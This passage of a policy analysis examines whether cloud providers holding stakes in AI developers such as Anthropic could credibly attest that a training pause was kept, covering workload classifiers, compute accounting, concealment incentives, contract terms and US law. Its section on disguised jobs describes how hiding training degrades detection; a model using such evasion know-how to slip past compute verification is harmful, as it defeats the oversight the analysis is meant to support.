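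This approach suits a pause well, because the developer would declare a short list of permitted work. But it depends on how completely the recordings cover that work. When Kimpson left all idle time out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm during nearly all idle time, so the mistake was obvious. With a different gap, the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. A provider would need to check its detector regularly against jobs it knew were training. It would probably also need new recordings whenever the developer released a model or changed its serving software.

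The experiments were also much smaller than the jobs a provider would have to judge. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip, as did Kimpson, whose test model had only 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari used up to eight chips at a time. All three studies used NVIDIA chips, whereas much of Anthropic's computing at Google will run on Google's own TPUs. Rahman and Tajdari found that a classifier trained on one type of NVIDIA data-center chip was more than 90% accurate on others. This is a hopeful sign, but it does not show that the classifier would work on another company's chips.

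If 3.06% of chips doing inference looked like chips in training, a cluster of 100,000 chips doing inference would show about 3,000 false positives at any moment. A frontier training run occupies thousands of connected chips for weeks, so the provider would look for large groups and persistent patterns, which random errors would mostly not produce. Systematic errors could produce them, because if a certain kind of inference resembles training, it will do so on every chip that runs it.

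Detection is less accurate when a developer deliberately disguises its jobs. On the hardest disguised jobs, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right only 43% to 87% of the time. For one of the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried, detection fell to between 48% and 88%, until they added a rule that brought it back to at least 98%. Disguise also slowed training by 28% to 69% in their tests. A developer secretly breaking a pause would have good reason to accept that slowdown, so the figures for undisguised jobs overstate how well a provider would detect a secret violation, which is the case that worries a relying party most.

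*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes workload classification as a useful supplement that is too coarse to verify compliance by itself. Later experiments have improved accuracy considerably, but classifiers still sort jobs into broad types, and a pause may permit some jobs of a type and forbid others.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the signal

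In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers to a set of tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make better answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next batch. The weights don't change while the model generates answers, so the chips are doing inference during that step, even though the process as a whole is training.

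In reinforcement learning, much of the time goes to generating the model's responses. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. In the paper's own, smaller tests, it took 49%, or 58% when the model wrote out longer reasoning. Developers use the same software to generate these responses as to serve customers.

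One round of generation also typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, according to *SortedRL* (2026). A five-second recording from the middle of such a round would contain no weight update, the step that most helped Gargiulo and Kulp recognize training. Neither they nor Kimpson included reinforcement learning among their training jobs, and it is not one of the categories in Rahman and Tajdari's count of training runs. Their accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a provider could recognize reinforcement learning.

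If the same chips both generated answers and updated weights, a provider that watched for longer would eventually see an update. But developers often run the two tasks at once to save time, and may put them on separate machines, in which case the generating machines only run inference. A provider might still notice that those machines receive new weights after every update but few outside requests, and ask the developer why.

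Even if a provider could perfectly distinguish training from inference, it might not be able to tell whether a developer had broken its promise to pause. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, distinguishes between inference that serves customers and inference used for training inside the laboratory. A developer could spend a pause generating and scoring answers, store them, and train on them the day the pause ended. The provider could truthfully classify all of that work as inference, but whether it broke the promise would depend on what the promise covered. The line between training and inference may also get harder to draw, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that their telemetry will become less distinct as the two converge.

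### Counting the computing

Compute accounting lets the provider estimate how much computing a customer used beyond what its declared work needed. Baker and colleagues treat this as the way to check that no large undeclared job is running in a known data center. The provider estimates the total by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved. It then subtracts the computing needed for the declared work.

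Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 a day. If the inference the developer declares explains 95% of this, the unexplained 5% is about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, which would add up to 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. That is a tenth of the 10^26 threshold above which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run.

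The unexplained 5% may not be training, because a small error in the estimate could produce it. If the chips averaged 42% of their top speed instead of 40%, the total would be 5% higher. The provider would have to know that average to within two percentage points to detect a gap of this size. It would also need an equally good estimate of the computing used for the declared inference, and much of the data for that would come from the developer. A provider that resells the developer's models could check some of that data against its own sales records.

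Power readings can narrow the estimate, but not by much on their own. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a power meter would fail to rule out if the operator were trying to avoid detection. Based on measurements of NVIDIA A100 chips, the worst case was 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The energy used per operation varies so much that the same power reading is consistent with very different amounts of work. Under the tightest restrictions in the paper, which included re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, the figure fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

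The 0.059 is a fraction of the machine's peak performance. For chips running at 40% of that peak, it equals about 15% of the work they do. A provider has more information than a power meter gives, so it might do better, but 5% is not a pessimistic assumption. The table shows what different gaps would amount to in the same 100,000-chip cluster.

| Unexplained share of the work | FLOP per day | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP | Total after six weeks |
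|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 × 10^22 | 289 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 5% | 1.7 × 10^23 | 58 | 7.3 × 10^24 |
| 15% | 5.2 × 10^23 | 19 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

An attestation therefore needs to state a tolerance, the largest amount of computing that could have gone unexplained without changing the provider's finding. A provider that wrote only "no training took place" would be claiming more than it could know. If the tolerance were stated, a rival developer could judge for itself whether the possible breach was large enough to matter.

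The tolerance should be stated in FLOP as well as a percentage, because 5% is more computing on a larger cluster or over a longer pause. Over a year, the 5% in this example would come to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer also rents from other companies, those companies' tolerances add to this one.

### What an honest provider could sign

Take a provider that wants only to tell the truth, has good telemetry, and hosts the cluster in the example from December 1 to January 15. It could be fairly confident about large-scale pretraining, which would occupy thousands of connected chips for weeks and affect several kinds of record at once. It could not rule out smaller training jobs within its tolerance, or say what the developer would later do with the text its models generated. It would have to write "consistent with inference" instead of "inference", because the generating part of reinforcement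 learning can look the same. The strongest statement it could sign would be something like this:

"We found no job with the telemetry of large-scale pretraining on the 100,000 chips we rented to this customer between December 1 and January 15. All but 5% (about 8 × 10^24 FLOP) of the customer's estimated computing on those chips in that period was consistent with the inference it declared."

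## When an investor-provider would report a breach

That statement assumes the provider wants only to tell the truth. Suppose that three weeks into a pause, Amazon's engineers found thousands of connected chips doing what looked like pretraining for Anthropic's next model. Amazon could report the run, or it could sign a statement that it had found no breach. If it cared only about money, it would compare the cost of reporting with the cost of keeping quiet, allowing for the chance that the breach came out some other way.

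### What a report would cost the provider

Amazon's largest cost would probably be the fall in the value of its stake. A developer caught breaking a public promise might face lawsuits, new regulation and customers who no longer believed its other safety claims. Amazon would bear about 14.6% of any loss in Anthropic's value through its shares, and an additional amount through its convertible notes. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), while the shares traded at around $76 on November 24. At those prices, the notes would lose value almost exactly as the shares do, and Amazon's right to repayment would protect it only if the share price fell by more than 90%.

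The loss would also show up quickly. Most of the $62.9 billion that Amazon gained on private investments between January and September 2026 came from Anthropic, and Alphabet has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its private stake, as Lichtenberg notes. A fall in Anthropic's value would probably reduce both companies' profits in the next quarter's results.

The prospect of losing cloud sales gives Amazon less reason to hide a breach than the size of the contracts suggests. Under its take-or-pay commitment, Anthropic would still owe rent if a training run were halted. It could also switch the chips to inference and serve more customers. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing in the autumn, which suggests that it had more demand than capacity. Amazon might therefore lose almost no rent in the first few months after a report.

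But a minimum payment is worth only what the customer can pay. Anthropic's minimums to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average $34 billion a year. *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (Duprey, 2026) reports that its revenue over the latest twelve months was $35.3 billion and that it made an operating loss. Anthropic is in no immediate danger of running out of money. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and the share sales in November raised over $100 billion more. Together, these cover only about a quarter of its $895 billion in total computing commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure alone. Anthropic can pay the remaining commitments only if its revenue grows a great deal or investors keep supplying money, and a scandal could interfere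 with both. So the provider's risk of not being paid lies mostly in the later years of the contract.

Some of the clouds' income from Anthropic has no guaranteed minimum. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that the fees Anthropic pays the clouds for reselling Claude rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. These fees would shrink if customers left Claude. The clouds could also lose income from any capacity Anthropic might have rented beyond its minimum.

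Microsoft has a more direct interest in OpenAI's solvency. According to figures that Prior and Bishop reported, OpenAI owed Microsoft billions of dollars in June and supplies about a tenth of Microsoft's revenue. Reporting a breach by OpenAI could therefore cost Microsoft heavily in lost business as well as in share value.

A provider that sells its own models has a reason to report a breach. If Anthropic had to abandon a secret run, its next model would arrive later, and some business customers might try Amazon's Nova or Google's Gemini in the meantime, perhaps without changing cloud accounts. Google would gain more than Amazon because Gemini, unlike Nova, competes at the frontier. In a joint pause, Google would have a further reason to report, since proof that Anthropic had cheated might release Google DeepMind from its own promise. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its partners may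 give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", and may use what they learn about Anthropic to improve competing products.

Reporting a breach might also worry the provider's other customers, who expect discretion from whoever runs their computers. If Amazon published evidence about one customer's secret project, others might wonder what the company was recording about them. They would worry less if that customer had agreed to the reporting in advance and the report covered only the size and type of the job.

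### The reporting condition

A short calculation combines these motives. Let D be the provider's net loss from reporting, which is the fall in the value of its stake plus the profit it loses on future sales, minus the gain to its own model business. Let q be the chance that a concealed breach comes to light anyway. If it does, the provider still loses D, because the same investors and customers learn the same news, and it also incurs a penalty, L, for having lied.

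Reporting costs D for certain. Concealing costs D + L with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is q(D + L). The provider reports if D is less than q(D + L), which rearranges to:

L > D(1 − q)/q

Suppose a provider owns 14.7% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and exposing a breach would cut the developer's value by 10%. The provider's stake would then lose $14.7 billion. Suppose also that the provider would lose $3 billion in profit on future sales but gain $2 billion from its own model. D is then $15.7 billion. The stake and valuation are close to Amazon's actual position in late November, but the other three inputs are guesses.

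If the breach had only a 10% chance of coming out, the provider would report it only if the penalty for lying exceeded $141.3 billion. That threshold would fall to $15.7 billion at a 50% chance and $1.7 billion at a 90% chance. The table shows the effect of changing one guess at a time.

| Change to the example | D | L needed if q = 0.1 | L needed if q = 0.5 | L needed if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
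| None | $15.7 billion | $141.3 billion | $15.7 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Developer's value falls 5% | $8.4 billion | $75.2 billion | $8.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Developer's value falls 30% | $45.1 billion | $405.9 billion | $45.1 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Provider owns 23.6%, as Amazon would with all its notes converted | $24.6 billion | $221.4 billion | $24.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Provider's own model gains $20 billion | −$2.3 billion | None | None | None |

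In the last row, the provider makes money by reporting, so no threat of a penalty is needed. This might describe Google if Gemini had enough to gain from Anthropic's trouble, and that gain would not have to be unusually large. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Google $13.4 billion at the same valuation. With the same $3 billion of lost profit on cloud sales, any gain to Gemini above $16.4 billion would make D negative.

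The most important guess is how far the developer's share price would fall, and the little evidence available is ambiguous. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced that it was delaying pretraining. If investors were partly rewarding restraint, the shares would presumably lose some of that gain when investors learned that the restraint was false. But investors might also reason that a developer training in secret was getting ahead. The price might then hardly move, and the provider would have little financial reason to hide the breach.

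A 10% fall is also well within the stock's ordinary range. Anthropic opened at $111.50 on November 19 and was below its $83 offering price five days later, according to CNA's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). Duprey put the drop from the first day's peak at about 34% and linked it to a high valuation and rising interest rates. Amazon's shares in Anthropic lost roughly $75 billion in those four sessions, about five times D in the example, without any breach. Amazon can evidently survive a loss of $15.7 billion, although it is harder to decide to cause such a loss than to tolerate one caused by the market.

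Amazon's market value gives another way to judge the penalties. *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* (Liverance, 2026) puts the company's Anthropic shares at 5.5% of its market value, which implies that Amazon is worth about $2.9 trillion. A scandal over a false attestation could plausibly cost Amazon $15.7 billion, about half a percent of that value. A penalty of $141.3 billion, nearly 5%, is harder to imagine unless large numbers of cloud customers left.

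The condition probably makes reporting look slightly more attractive than it is, because it includes only the loss that concealment might avoid. If the secret run succeeded, the developer would have a better model, and the provider would own part of the gain. Suppose an undiscovered breach would raise the developer's value by 5%, which would be worth $7.4 billion to the provider. Adding that amount to D would raise the penalty needed at even odds from $15.7 billion to about $23 billion.

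A provider's executives would have to guess q, and they could easily guess too low. Many people, including engineers at both companies, would know about a large secret run, and any of them might talk. The model might also reveal the run if it were released soon after the pause and was much better than expected. But most of this might happen years later, after the executives who made the decision had moved on.

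### What a clean report is worth

A relying party sees only the provider's signed statement, not the calculation behind it, and has to decide how much to revise its beliefs in response.

Suppose that developers break 200 of 1,000 pauses, so the chance of a breach before anyone reports is 20%. The provider's instruments detect 80% of breaches and never raise a false alarm. An honest provider would report 160 breaches and miss 40. It would issue clean reports for the other 840 pauses, including the 40 with missed breaches, so the chance of a breach after a clean report would be 4.8%.

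Now suppose the provider conceals half of the breaches it detects. It issues 80 more false clean reports, so 120 of its 920 clean reports are wrong. The chance of a breach after a clean report is then 13.0%. If it conceals every breach it detects, it issues a clean report in all 1,000 cases, and the chance stays at 20%, so the relying party learns nothing from the report.

The figure is also 13.0% if, instead of assuming that the provider conceals at random, a rival developer thinks there is a 50% chance that it always reports and a 50% chance that it never does. This is probably the more realistic reading, because under the reporting condition a provider either has enough to fear from lying or does not. The rival can't tell which because it doesn't know the provider's D, q or L.

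Better detection does little to fix this. With a perfect detector and a provider that conceals half of what it finds, the chance of a breach after a clean report is still 11.1%. If the detector stayed at 80% but the provider concealed only a tenth of what it found, the chance would be 6.5%. In this example, spending to make the provider more likely to report would therefore give more assurance than spending on its instruments.

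Amazon would lose money by reporting that Anthropic had breached the pause, so a relying party would have little reason to suspect that it made the accusation up. A report against the provider's own interest therefore deserves more weight than one that finds no breach, though Amazon could still have misread its telemetry.

This stops being true when the provider would gain from the accusation. SpaceX, which both hosts Anthropic and competes with it, might benefit if other companies believed that Anthropic had cheated. Suppose such a provider reported every breach it detected but also made false accusations in a tenth of the pauses that developers kept. It would issue 160 true reports and 80 false ones, so only two-thirds of its accusations would be correct. Its clean reports would still be almost as reliable as an honest provider's, since the chance of a breach after a clean report would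 be 5.3% instead of 4.8%.

A relying party should therefore consider whether each provider would gain or lose by reporting a breach. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, so its word that OpenAI has stopped training is weak evidence. Its word that Anthropic has stopped is better evidence, because Microsoft probably has more to gain than to lose from exposing a breach by Anthropic. Amazon hosts OpenAI and owns a large stake in Anthropic, so its word may be better evidence about OpenAI than about Anthropic, provided that it does not also have a large financial interest in OpenAI.

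### Collusion without a bribe

Jean Tirole analyzed a similar problem in a 1986 paper on collusion in organizations. An employer who cannot observe a worker directly hires a supervisor to do it. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of something the worker would prefer to hide, and can suppress that proof but not forge it. Because the worker may pay for silence, Tirole's solution is for the employer to pay the supervisor at least as much for reporting as the worker would pay to prevent it.

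In a training pause, the relying party corresponds to the employer, the provider to the supervisor and the developer to the worker. The provider's stake already gives it a reason to keep quiet, so the developer does not need to offer a bribe. There may therefore be no payment or message for an investigator to find.

Tirole's remedy would be expensive here. In the example where D is $15.7 billion, if the breach has an even chance of coming out and the penalty for lying is $5 billion, concealing it has an expected cost of $10.35 billion. The provider would therefore need a reward of more than $5.35 billion to make reporting worthwhile. A rival developer might conceivably have that much at stake, but few people would believe an accusation it had paid billions for. Tirole's supervisor also cannot fabricate proof, whereas a cloud provider keeps its own records and could alter them to collect a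 large reward for a breach that never happened.

Punishing the developer more severely also gives a provider that owns shares in it a stronger reason to hide a breach. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) identifies a similar effect in a model of shareholders, managers and auditors, where raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer the auditor and so makes collusion more expensive to prevent. If a government fined Anthropic $50 billion for breaking a pause, Amazon would bear about $7.3 billion of it through its shares. The fine would strengthen Anthropic's reason to comply, but also Amazon's reason to hide a breach. A penalty on the provider for false statements avoids this problem because it raises L without changing D.

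Kofman and Lawarree also compared an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, with an external auditor, who is expensive but honest. They found that it may be best to use the external auditor at random. An investor-provider resembles the internal auditor because it already has the records and has reasons to be lenient. An occasional outside check would increase q without the cost of auditing every pause.

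The reporting condition gives a rough estimate of how often an outside auditor would need to examine a pause. If D is $15.7 billion and the penalty for lying is $30 billion, the provider reports when q is above 34%. An auditor who would find a concealed breach 80% of the time would then have to examine about 43% of pauses, assuming the breach could not come to light any other way. With a penalty of $100 billion, the auditor would have to examine about 17%. Both figures depend on the auditor being honest, which is an assumption in Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model.

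Their later paper, *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996), drops the assumption that the employer knows whether its auditor is honest. Deterring collusion then means paying honest auditors to refuse bribes they would have refused anyway. Allowing some collusion avoids that expense but weakens the deterrent. For a training pause, the equivalent waste would be paying for outside checks on a provider that would have reported truthfully without them. A relying party with a great deal to lose from a hidden breach would probably accept that waste, while one with less to lose might prefer to accept the 13.0%.

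A provider could also avoid the dilemma by not looking for breaches. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to the case where the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring rather than to misreport what monitoring found. Not monitoring seems the more likely temptation for a cloud provider. Amazon might never run the classifier on Anthropic's largest cluster, or might set the threshold so high that nothing triggered it. It could then truthfully sign a statement that it had found no breach. If a breach came out later, nobody could show that Amazon had known, so the penalty would probably be smaller than for lying.

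Bac and Kucuksenel found that the employer can ignore this kind of collusion when monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. A cloud provider partly meets this condition because it already collects much of the telemetry for billing and maintenance, but following up on suspicious jobs takes extra effort. An attestation could describe the tests the provider ran as well as what it found, so that readers could at least see when a test was missing.

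### The case for trusting an investor-provider

If the provider decides by comparing expected losses, as assumed so far, there are good reasons to think it would often report honestly. The most important is that cloud providers depend on the trust of a very large number of customers. A company that hands its records to Amazon relies on Amazon's word about security, backups and access. If Amazon had knowingly signed a false statement about Anthropic, customers might doubt its other statements, and the damage could spread far beyond one developer. Amazon's market value is about 18 times that of its Anthropic shares, so it would be reckless to endanger much of that value to protect a tenth of what the shares are worth.

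It is less clear that customers would act on their doubts. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold two-thirds of the cloud market, and that switching providers is slow and expensive because large amounts of data take time to move, providers charge fees for taking data out, and discounts often depend on a promise to spend a certain amount. A retailer that rents Amazon's servers may also not care much whether Amazon misled a rival AI developer. Governments would probably care more, especially if they had relied on the statement themselves, but public agencies that depend on the cloud for many of their operations, as Ramzanali describes, could not leave quickly either.

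Securities law gives the provider a second reason to be honest, now that Anthropic is a listed company. Investors who bought its shares while relying on a false public statement could sue whoever made it. If they bought a billion shares during the pause at about $76 each, and the hidden breach had kept the price 10% too high, they would have overpaid by $7.6 billion. Even if the provider had to repay all of this, with no other penalty, it would report a breach in the earlier example only if the chance of exposure was above 67%. It would probably pay less, because Anthropic would presumably be the main defendant and such cases usually settle for much less than the estimated losses.

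Liability of this kind would also depend on the statement being public, because a private letter from Amazon to OpenAI would not affect what investors paid for Anthropic's shares. The law may matter more to the executives who sign than to the company, since they gain little from protecting Amazon's stake and could lose their careers over a false statement. A provider that hid a breach would also take a risk by selling its shares in the developer, so it might have to hold them until the breach became public.

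Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic, which also gives them less reason to hide a breach, since a provider that had no part in it has less to fear from an investigation. But they still have a financial motive to hide it. Technopolis News reports that their shares become ordinary voting stock when sold, so they would get the full market price.

Competition between cloud providers should also help. If Microsoft discovered that Amazon had covered up a breach by Anthropic, it could embarrass both Amazon, its cloud rival, and Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Amazon's estimate of q should therefore be higher if its competitors are alert.

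But the competitors increasingly own shares in the same developer. Google and Microsoft both took part in November's private sale of Anthropic stock. If Google exposed a cover-up by Amazon and Anthropic's value fell 10% as a result, Google would lose about $13.4 billion. To profit from exposing it, Google would have to expect to gain more than that from new cloud customers and extra sales of Gemini. It might well expect to, but without the stake it would not have to weigh that loss.

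The effect on Microsoft is probably much smaller. Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion of the $26 billion private sale, according to Technopolis News, so the other five buyers, including Microsoft, took about $6 billion between them. Microsoft also has its earlier investment in Anthropic, but it owned about 27% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 1% rise from Anthropic's difficulties would be worth $2.7 billion to Microsoft. Cross-holdings therefore weaken the rivalry between Amazon and Google over Anthropic more than they weaken Microsoft's rivalry with either company.

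Unfortunately, Microsoft is also the least likely of the three to see a breach by Anthropic, because it has the smallest computing contract and no telemetry from the other two companies' data centers.

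## What contracts and law allow a provider to say

If Amazon found a breach and decided to report it, its lawyers would first have to check whether its contract with Anthropic allowed the report. They would have to do the same before Amazon signed a statement that it had found no breach, because that would also tell outsiders what a customer was doing with Amazon's computers.

### What a provider may disclose now

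Amazon, Google and Microsoft publish standard terms for cloud customers. Anthropic and OpenAI are large enough to negotiate their own contracts, which probably protect them better than the standard terms would. Published accounts of Anthropic's filed contracts don't describe the confidentiality clauses, and OpenAI has filed no contracts. The standard terms show where a negotiation would start.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises in its June 2026 Customer Agreement not to disclose a customer's content to any government or third party unless the law or a binding order requires it. Content means what the customer transfers to AWS for processing or storage, plus the results, so it includes a developer's code, data and weights. It probably doesn't include readings from Amazon's own power meters and network switches, which the customer never transferred. The agreement's confidentiality clause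 doesn't stop Amazon from sharing those readings either, because it protects only Amazon's information. Under these standard terms, Amazon may therefore be free to tell others how busy a customer's chips were, though a frontier developer's lawyers have presumably negotiated terms that prevent this.

The same agreement bars customers from making public statements about their use of AWS, so a developer on standard terms would need Amazon's permission to announce that it had stopped training there.

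Google Cloud's terms are stricter. Neither party may publish anything discussing the customer's use of the services without the other's written consent, which can be given by email. Google would therefore need Anthropic's consent to announce that Anthropic had stopped training on its chips. A private letter to OpenAI might fall outside that clause, but another clause allows Google to share a customer's confidential information only with employees, agents, subcontractors and professional advisers who need it, unless legal process requires wider disclosure.

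A customer agreement from Microsoft (2024) defines confidential information as anything non-public that a reasonable person should understand to be confidential, including customer data. Microsoft's *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data* separates customer data from "service-generated data", which Microsoft produces by running the service. Telemetry seems to be service-generated data, but it could still be confidential, since a reasonable person would understand that a frontier developer doesn't want its training schedule published.

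A careful provider would therefore ask for the developer's written consent before making any statement. Unless a government orders disclosure, the developer could then decide whether anyone else learns the results of a check on its own conduct.

### The clauses an attestation would need

The provider and the developer could solve this by signing a separate agreement before the pause begins. The developer would consent in advance to every statement and give up the right to withdraw that consent until the provider had issued its last one. Otherwise, a developer that wanted to resume training in secret could withdraw its consent first. The agreement should also set due dates for the statements, so that relying parties would notice if one were missing.

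The developer's consent would have to cover adverse findings. If the developer could approve each statement, the parties relying on those statements would see only favorable ones. The developer could have a few days to explain a suspicious job. The provider would then publish its finding, whether or not it accepted the explanation. To protect trade secrets, the published finding could give only the job's dates, size and type.

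An outside checker would need permission to see the telemetry and the classifier's settings. Google's standard terms might allow this for an auditor that Google hires as its adviser, but probably not for one that works for a rival developer. The provider would also need answers from the developer. AWS's Service Terms require customers to supply information about their content that Amazon reasonably requests to verify compliance with their agreement. If Anthropic had promised in that agreement not to train, Amazon could use this clause to ask what a suspicious job was for.

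The provider also needs protection from retaliation, because an unauthorized report could cost it a large amount of guaranteed revenue. Anthropic can end its cloud contracts over a serious, unfixed breach. The standard AWS and Google terms allow 30 days to fix a breach, but nobody can undo a disclosure. If Amazon reported a violation without consent, Anthropic might therefore be able to escape its $110 billion minimum commitment.

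A workable clause might read:

"Anthropic consents to Amazon publishing, on the 1st and 15th of each month until 60 days after the pause ends, whether it found training above the agreed size. Anthropic may not withdraw this consent. A report made in good faith does not breach any agreement between the parties, and Anthropic will not seek a court order to prevent it."

Even this would not stop Anthropic from renting its next block of capacity elsewhere, since a customer can always give another reason for changing suppliers. The agreement should also protect the provider's engineers, who may be the first to notice a breach and could face pressure from both companies to ignore it.

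### What a competing provider would learn

To confirm a pause, a provider has to know when the developer stopped training and when it started again, which is valuable information to a competitor. If Google DeepMind learned that Anthropic had resumed pretraining in mid-January, it could estimate when the next Claude model would appear and plan its own release around that date. Google's cloud staff can probably see much of this information already, but preparing an attestation would put it in one document and require more people to read it.

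AWS promises not to use a customer's content, or usage data identified with the customer's account, to compete with the customer's products. It may still use information about how customers use its services to improve those services. Google may use a customer's confidential information only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the contract. Both promises would be hard to enforce, because an executive who knows that a rival has restarted training can't forget it and could give other reasons for any decision that followed.

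Investors can also learn about a developer through channels that have nothing to do with telemetry. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain internal documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes what its staff found:

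- At least one provider had a right to be consulted by its developer and to receive advance notice of important decisions. Such a provider might hear of a pause, or of its end, before the public did.
- At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. One provider saw weekly revenue trends.
- At least one partnership let the companies place employees in each other's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology.
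- At least one provider could obtain the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

FTC staff anonymized these findings, so readers can't tell which company had which right. They collected the documents only up to September 2024, and the companies have since renegotiated some terms. The staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. Still, the findings are better evidence than the standard terms, because they come from the actual partnerships.

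They also suggest that separating the team that reads telemetry from the team that builds models would not be enough, because information could still reach the model builders through investor briefings or shared engineers.

Shared engineers also complicate the attestation. An Amazon engineer working inside Anthropic might know that a training run was under way. Amazon could then attest that its classifier had found nothing, which would be true but badly misleading. The attestation should therefore cover what the provider's staff know as well as what its instruments detect.

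### When a verified pause could break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause could be condemned per se because it resembles an agreement among competitors to limit output.

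The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. Felstead sees little danger when each developer decides for itself, since Section 1 requires an agreement. Anthropic decided on its current delay itself, so a statement from Amazon confirming it would probably raise no Section 1 problem. A formal agreement among developers to stop is much riskier. The risk falls between these two if each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's products.

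Safety may not be an accepted defense to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would have to risk years of litigation, and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses, to find out.

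Verification adds to the risk because, as Felstead points out, the features that make a pause credible also help prove that an agreement exists. A signed attestation sent to each participant would be useful evidence for a plaintiff.

A shared cloud provider resembles Felstead's auditor, but it could be harder to defend. Competitors can break the law by coordinating through a company they all deal with, which courts call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organized one among book publishers to raise e-book prices. If Microsoft told OpenAI that Anthropic would stop training if OpenAI did too, it would be passing on an offer between rivals. Reporting only that Anthropic had stopped would be less risky, but it would still help developers check that their rivals were keeping their promises, as members of a cartel need to do.

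Until 2023, US antitrust agencies offered some protection to exchanges of business data collected by a third party, if the data were over three months old and didn't identify individual companies. An attestation wouldn't have met those conditions, because it has to be recent and name the developer to be useful.

Google also makes frontier models, so when it receives information about Anthropic's training, it is learning about a competitor. If Google DeepMind joined the same pause, Google would be both the intermediary and a party to the agreement.

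The developers could reduce the danger by having providers report to an independent body, which would publish only whether each developer had met its own announced commitment. Providers would not pass on restart dates, product plans or the amount of computing used. This would remove some useful detail from the attestation, including the tolerance in FLOP, unless the independent body published that detail in a form that revealed little about the developer's business.

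### Who could sue over a false attestation

A lawsuit by Anthropic's shareholders would probably rest on Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. The shareholders would have to prove that the provider made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, that it knew this or was reckless, and that they lost money as a result. They would also have to show they relied on the statement, but courts usually presume this when the statement was public and the shares trade in an efficient market.

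In *Janus Capital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that only the person with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under this rule. If Anthropic announced that Amazon had privately confirmed the pause, investors might have a claim against Anthropic but a much weaker one against Amazon. Amazon should therefore publish and sign its own statement.

Such a claim would probably fail if the provider had made an honest mistake, and might fail if it had avoided looking for breaches. Saying nothing carries even less legal risk, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie* (2024) that investors can't use the rule's ban on misleading statements to sue over a pure omission. A provider that discovered a breach and stopped issuing statements might owe investors nothing, unless its silence made an earlier statement misleading.

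The FTC could act under its power to prohibit deceptive practices. It would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It would not have to show that the provider intended to deceive anyone, which would help if the provider was merely careless. It would also have to explain how the statement affected consumers, which would be easier for a public claim about AI safety than for a private letter to OpenAI. Only the FTC can enforce this law, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision reduced its power to recover money for victims. Many states have similar laws, some of which allow private lawsuits.

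A rival developer that had stopped training because of a false attestation might have lost the most, but it couldn't sue under the contract between Amazon and Anthropic if that contract followed AWS's standard terms, which, like Google's, give outsiders no rights. It would need its own contract with the provider, or a statement addressed to it by name. Even without a contract, many US courts allow claims for negligent misrepresentation against a business that carelessly supplies false information to a known group to guide that group's decisions. Such a group might include a named rival but would not include the general public.

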